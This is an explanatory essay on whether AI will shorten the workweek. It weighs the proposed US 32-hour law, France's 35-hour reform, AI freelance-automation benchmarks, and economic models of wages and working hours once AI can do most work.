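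The bill covers only employees who are entitled to overtime, which excludes many salaried managers and professionals. Takano's office said in May, in *Takano, Adams, Sanders Reintroduce Restoring Overtime Pay Act* (2026), that 8 per cent of full-time salaried workers now qualify on the basis of their salaries alone, compared with nearly 63 per cent in 1975. Others qualify because of the kind of work they do. Still, AI saves the most time in office jobs, so a bill meant to share out the gains from AI would not reach many of the people producing them. It would cover plenty of cooks and warehouse workers, whose work a chatbot can't speed up much.

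The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supports the bill, as do the car workers' and service workers' unions. It is very unlikely to pass soon. The 2024 version got a Senate hearing but never left committee, and it expired in January 2025, according to BillTrack50. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) described such a proposal as unlikely to get far in Congress. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and the bill will lapse then unless both chambers pass it within weeks.

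### Could AI give 35 million Americans a 32-hour week?

Supporters of a shorter week often cite an estimate that AI could allow 35 million American workers, or 28 per cent of the workforce, to move to a 32-hour week within a decade. Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) produced it for Autonomy, the British think tank that helped run the four-day-week pilot. Schor credits Autonomy in her book, but Sataua attributes the estimate to an analysis that Schor published in 2026 with the Political Economy Research Institute in Massachusetts. The estimate's decade ends in 2033, so three of the ten years have already passed.

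DailyAI reports that the estimate draws on forecasts from the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs, and assumes that AI raises productivity by 1.5 per cent a year. Goldman Sachs uses a similar figure for the United States, assuming nearly everyone adopts the technology over ten years. Growth of 1.5 per cent a year compounds to about 16 per cent over a decade. Producing as much in 32 hours as in 40 requires a 25 per cent gain in productivity, so the average worker would fall short. The 35 million must be people whose jobs AI speeds up much more than average.

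The estimate also assumes that all of the gain goes to free time and none to higher pay or profits. By Schor's own calculation, Americans have taken far less than all of their gains as free time since 1973. Goldman's economists expect some of the time AI frees to go to new tasks.

The totals aren't quite consistent either. If 35 million people are 28 per cent of the workforce, the workforce is 125 million. But Garcia and colleagues also say that 128 million people, or 71 per cent, could cut their hours by a tenth, which implies a workforce of 180 million, and 35 million is only 19 per cent of that.

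Even so, the estimate is not absurd as a claim about technology. In business and financial jobs, the share of working hours that AI saves doubled in a year to 3.2 per cent. If it kept doubling, it would pass 20 per cent before 2029, though one doubling is weak evidence that three more will follow. The estimate's weaker assumption is about who gets the time saved. Autonomy acknowledged this in its British edition, which identified "an opportunity and not a destiny", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*. It said the outcome would depend on conditions including wages, government policy and union membership.

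Schor told the senators that the country won't reach a 32-hour week without government help, and that large gains from AI with no cut in the workweek would "turbocharge layoffs". The economist Alex Tabarrok points out that people are horrified by the idea that AI might cause 40 per cent unemployment but delighted by the idea of a three-day week, though both remove two fifths of the work (Fortune, 2026). The difference is how a country divides the remaining work, which an individual worker can't change by wanting less.

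### The case against a shorter legal week

A worker who keeps her weekly pay and drops from 40 hours to 32 costs her employer 25 per cent more per hour. A software firm might offset that cost with AI, but a care home mostly can't, and it would also have to find more staff to cover its shifts. Critics of the 2024 bill objected that many companies would have to hire extra workers or lose productivity, according to IBJ's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill calling for U.S. to adopt 32-hour workweek*.

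In the Finnish column *32 tunnin työviikko?* (MustRead, 2026), Roger Wessman objects that AI reduces the need for labour very unevenly, so shorter hours for everyone would do little to help the economy adjust. If AI did half the work of translators and none of the work of nurses, a 32-hour law would leave the country with too many translators and too few nurses. Defenders of a common limit can reply that over many years people would train for different jobs, and that the 40-hour week also applied both to trades that machines had transformed and to trades they had barely touched. The American bill's phase-in of about four years leaves little time for that adjustment.

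The most famous test was in France, which cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000, largely in the hope of spreading work over more people. If hourly output had stayed the same, employers would have needed 11 per cent more staff to produce as much (39/35 = 1.11). Officials estimated that the reform created roughly 350,000 jobs, but the government also cut employers' payroll taxes at the same time, which could have created jobs on its own.

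The economists Matthieu Chemin and Etienne Wasmer studied France's cut in working hours by comparing Alsace and Moselle with the rest of the country. Those two areas have two extra public holidays, which employers could count towards the reduction, so hours fell by less there. If shorter hours created jobs, employment should have grown more slowly there too, but Chemin and Wasmer found no significant difference. Their result weakens the claim that a shorter week spreads work around, but it also gives little support to predictions that one would destroy a lot of jobs. The French cut was about half as large as the one Sanders proposes.

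The law also did little to shorten the longest workweeks. Jarosch and colleagues note that the distribution of working hours in France before and after the reform suggests that people who already worked beyond the old standard continued to do so. When managers and professionals can ignore a limit, much of the competition to work long hours continues.

Spain's government recently proposed a more modest change, cutting the legal workweek from 40 hours to 37.5 with no loss of pay. New Labor Forum reports that opposition from business split the governing coalition, and the lower house of parliament voted the bill down in September 2025. The proposed limit almost exactly matched the hours that German full-time workers say they want.

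## Would people still be busy if AI could do most work?

Altman's forecast is about a "post-superintelligence world". People would probably still find plenty to do there, but it is much less certain that anyone would pay them for it. Nearly all the evidence on working hours comes from economies in which employers needed human workers.

Earlier machines mostly made an hour of human work more valuable. A driver with a lorry moves far more than a porter with a handcart, so her employer can afford to pay her more, and she can spend the extra pay on goods or on free time. If the lorry drives itself, it moves just as much, but nobody has a reason to pay her. The estimate that a doubling of pay would cut a 40-hour week to about 35 assumes that pay rises with productivity, so it is little use once that stops.

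Altman knows about this problem. In March 2026, four months before the podcast, he told a conference that capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this changes if people can't "outwork a GPU", the kind of chip that runs AI. According to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he didn't think anyone knew what to do about it. He has also called himself "not a long-term jobs doomer", so he didn't reverse his position in July. But his confidence that everybody will be busy and happy is odd when he doesn't know who will pay them.

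### How much paid work AI can do now

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A model described on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page raised it to 41.3 per cent in November. The same page lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 per cent.

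The index leaves out physical work, work that involves dealing with people, and work whose results take time to judge, which together make up most of what nurses, cooks and teachers do. Each project also comes with a written brief and the necessary files, while many employees spend part of their week finding out what needs doing. So AI can't yet do as much as 41 per cent of all jobs, though a sixteenfold rise in about a year is extremely fast.

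The index also gives a rough idea of costs. In July, the Center for AI Safety let the best model spend up to $150 per project. The projects had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, or about $22 an hour, so the limit was roughly $5 of computing for each hour of human work. But because so many attempts failed, each acceptable project could have cost up to $950, more than hiring the professional. With the same limit and November's success rate, an acceptable project would cost at most about $360, plus the client's time checking which projects were acceptable.

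### An hour of work for $2

Suppose a translator charges $30 for an hour's work, and AI then learns to do the same work for $2 of computing.

1. Her clients can get the translation for $2, so they won't pay her more for the same result.
2. She can still find work at about $2 an hour, because each hour she works saves somebody $2 of computing.
3. She can retrain, but AI can do other jobs too. If an hour of plumbing takes $9 of computing, she can earn up to $9 as a plumber.
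4. The economy grows as companies build more data centres, but an hour of plumbing still saves the same amount of computing, so her pay stops growing with the economy.

This is the main idea of Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. In the long run, the highest wage a person can earn is

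wage = value of a unit of computing × units of computing needed to do the same work.

People still earn something, but their share of all income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers could one day perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would then supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that physical work could still preserve a share of income for labour if robots stay expensive.

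AI wouldn't necessarily take every job. Restrepo thinks it would eventually do at least some of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or advancing science. People might keep working in hospitality and the arts because the computing power would be more useful elsewhere. Fortune (2026) summarised this as work that "simply isn't important enough to bother replacing". But pay for such work couldn't rise above the cost of the computing needed to replace it, since firms would then automate it.

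*We Won't be Missed* claims that living standards would no longer depend on human work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disagrees, arguing that people will still be needed to check what AI produces. The Center for AI Safety's results give this some support. An AI judge it tried accepted 17.9 per cent of one model's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 per cent. But checking is also work, and people will keep it only as long as AI is worse at it or somebody insists that a person sign off.

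### Would $2 an hour make people poor?

The translator wouldn't necessarily be poor on a wage of $2. If AI does every kind of work for a fifteenth of the old price, the things the translator buys may also cost a fifteenth as much, so $2 would buy what $30 used to. Restrepo shows that if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers' combined wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing things the old way.

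However, the zone would have to outbid data-centre companies for the land and energy it needs. If the translator's rent stays at $1,500 a month, she would have to work 750 hours at $2 an hour to pay it, more hours than a month contains. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails when other resources are scarce. He responds that AI would help expand their supply, and that wages and income from land would still rise when added together, though this second point is less reassuring for people who don't own land.

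*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies how wages might change as AI automates more work. In its model, producing anything requires many tasks, and AI learns the simplest ones first. Wages rise when a few tasks are automated, because people can concentrate on the rest, but fall when nearly all are automated, because everyone competes for the few that are left. Investment in new machines pushes wages back up, so the outcome depends on whether automation or investment proceeds faster.

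| Scenario | What AI automates | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything within 20 years | They rise a little, then collapse before AI can do everything |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst, then slow progress | Most tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

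Korinek and Suh chose the numbers to illustrate possibilities, so the dates aren't predictions. In the 20-year scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. If AI also automates research, the resulting technology could raise wages again, but a fixed supply of land or minerals would hold them down.

The collapse in wages in Korinek and Suh's model need not contradict Restrepo's reassurance, because the two use different starting points. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to what people would earn with no machines at all. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing, and he leaves ordinary machines out. Today's workers have plenty of machines, so their wages could fall further than his result suggests.

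Large changes could come well before AI can do everything. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Workers as a group would therefore earn about the same as without AI (1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99), and the owners of capital would receive the whole gain.

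Workers wouldn't share that result equally. Wages in office and professional jobs would be 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, and nearly one in five of these workers would be unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as construction, would be 34 per cent higher. If builders reacted to higher pay as workers have in the past, a 40-hour week would shrink to just under 38. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how likely this scenario is, and they leave out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten builders too.

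### Will buyers pay for a human?

The limit on the translator's pay depends on her clients caring only about the translation. If a customer wants a person to do the work, a cheaper machine is no substitute. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests and judges as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after AI could do everything. But they also note that it may become hard to defend keeping human judges if AI proves much fairer.

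Restrepo doubts that people's preference for human workers would protect many jobs. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as skilled as the world's best therapists were available at any hour. Some people surely would, but the effect on wages depends on how many would and how much they would pay.

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9 per cent of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) reviews studies of handmade goods and art for evidence that human-origin labels raise what people will pay, and rates that claim "supported in bounded domains". It found no direct systematic evidence for the stronger prediction that human labour will become a status good of the kind Veblen described.

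When buyers had their own money at stake, labeling a game as human-designed did not change how much they would pay for it. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people designed simple computer games by instructing an AI coding agent, and another AI designed games using the same agent without human help. Buyers said how much of their study earnings they would pay to play each game instead of a plain version, knowing they might really have to pay.

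In the main study, buyers offered an average of 37 cents for games people had designed and 47 cents for the AI's. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, but the gap between those two figures was too small to distinguish from chance. Buyers offered no more for human-designed games when they knew the designer would get the money.

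However, nearly nine in ten of the designers enjoyed the work at least moderately, and four in five were at least moderately proud of their game. Altman is right that people like making things for each other, but a market may not reward them for it.

The experiment tested only computer games. Buyers played each game for about a minute and never met its designer. An AI wrote the code even for the human-designed games, so nobody could buy an entirely handmade one. Conlon and Schwardmann say it is less clear whether the result applies to music or books, or to cases where buyers and makers know each other. The experiment provides very little evidence about services such as haircuts or nursing.

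Starbucks's decision to hire more baristas is stronger evidence of demand for human service than a survey, because it cost the company money. The economist Alex Imas points out in *What will be scarce?* that machines have long been able to make Starbucks drinks and that the company did automate more of the work. According to the version published by MIT FutureTech, Starbucks then decided this had been a mistake, rolled back some of the automation and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and good seats had led more customers to stay. Good seats don't require baristas, though, so human service may not explain all of the increase.

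We can't tell from Starbucks how much people would spend on human service if they were many times richer. In an exchange on Imas's site, a critic called Philip objected to guessing this from what billionaires buy today. He compared it to predicting how an American on $40,000 spends money by looking at someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income. That person presumably had several servants, while few Americans on $40,000 have any.

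On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas was asked about another difficulty. Baristas spend part of their wages on goods that machines make, but machines don't buy coffee from baristas, so money flows out of the human economy, which may become an ever smaller share of the whole. That needn't make baristas poor, because total spending on human services could still grow. If these services fell to a tenth of their present share while the economy grew to 20 times its size, spending on them would double.

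### Three ways it could turn out

Restrepo's model, like Korinek and Suh's, takes the amount of labour as given, so it predicts wages but not how many hours people would choose to work. Those hours would depend on whether customers wanted human service and whether people had another source of income.

| Where income comes from | Paid hours | Are people "secretly happy"? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who want a human | Perhaps much as now | Plausible, if the work is pleasant |
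| Capital or public payments | Probably far fewer | Plausible, if the income is enough |
| Badly paid work, or none | Very long for some, zero for others | Unlikely |

Altman's forecast best fits a world in which people's jobs are to serve other people. Workers would be useful to particular people, and the British app users didn't feel less happy at work while they were chatting. Their hours might also stay long, because AI can't do much to speed up an hour of company. But if richer customers paid them more, they might gradually take more time off, as workers did in the past, even if they still felt useful at work.

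If income came from capital or public payments, the workweek could become very short. Suppose a public wealth fund like the one OpenAI has proposed paid everyone $1,000 a week. Working 40 hours at $2 an hour would add only $80, and most people probably wouldn't bother unless they enjoyed the job. That would be close to Musk's forecast of optional work. Altman would be wrong about the workweek, though people could still be busy and happy. The cash experiment he helped fund is weak evidence about this scenario, because the recipients could still earn a normal wage.

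Without such a payment, the same $2 wage could lead to much longer hours. People who had to cover rent and food would take all the work they could get, and others would find none. Altman would be right that many people stayed busy, but they would have good reason to complain. Whether work became optional would depend on who owned the computing, not on how much people like to be useful. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource and distributing the income from it.

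### Cooking after robots can cook

Altman is probably right that people will keep cooking for each other after robots can do it well. Restaurants and frozen meals haven't ended home cooking, and a birthday dinner matters partly because of who made it. A better robot cook doesn't replace a father's cooking the way a cheaper translation replaces a translator's work.

But the father isn't paid. Someone who did four hours of paid work a week, spent 15 hours cooking and spent another 20 on her children and a choir would be busy for 39 hours, but she would still have the four-hour workweek that Altman says won't happen.

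Some historical evidence suggests that people might stay busy with unpaid work. Among Americans aged 25 to 54, unpaid work per person barely fell over the twentieth century, despite the arrival of washing machines and ready meals. People might hand more of this work to capable robots, since few value cleaning the bathroom for each other. They would probably keep the tasks they enjoy or that mean something to someone else.

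Some cooking would remain paid, because people like restaurants with human cooks. The boundary between paid and unpaid work depends partly on custom. If two neighbours each paid the other $20 to cook dinner instead of cooking for themselves, official statistics could show more paid work, although nobody would be busier. Paid hours would therefore be a poor measure of whether people had stayed useful.

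It is harder to say whether people would feel useful if they knew a machine could do better. Restrepo thinks work has made people feel that they would be missed, and that AGI would take this feeling away. After Conlon and Schwardmann's designers watched the AI make a game, they were slightly less proud of the games they made next, but their enjoyment of making them did not clearly fall. Strangers were going to play those games for a minute, so the designers had less reason to think anybody would miss them than people who cook for their families do.
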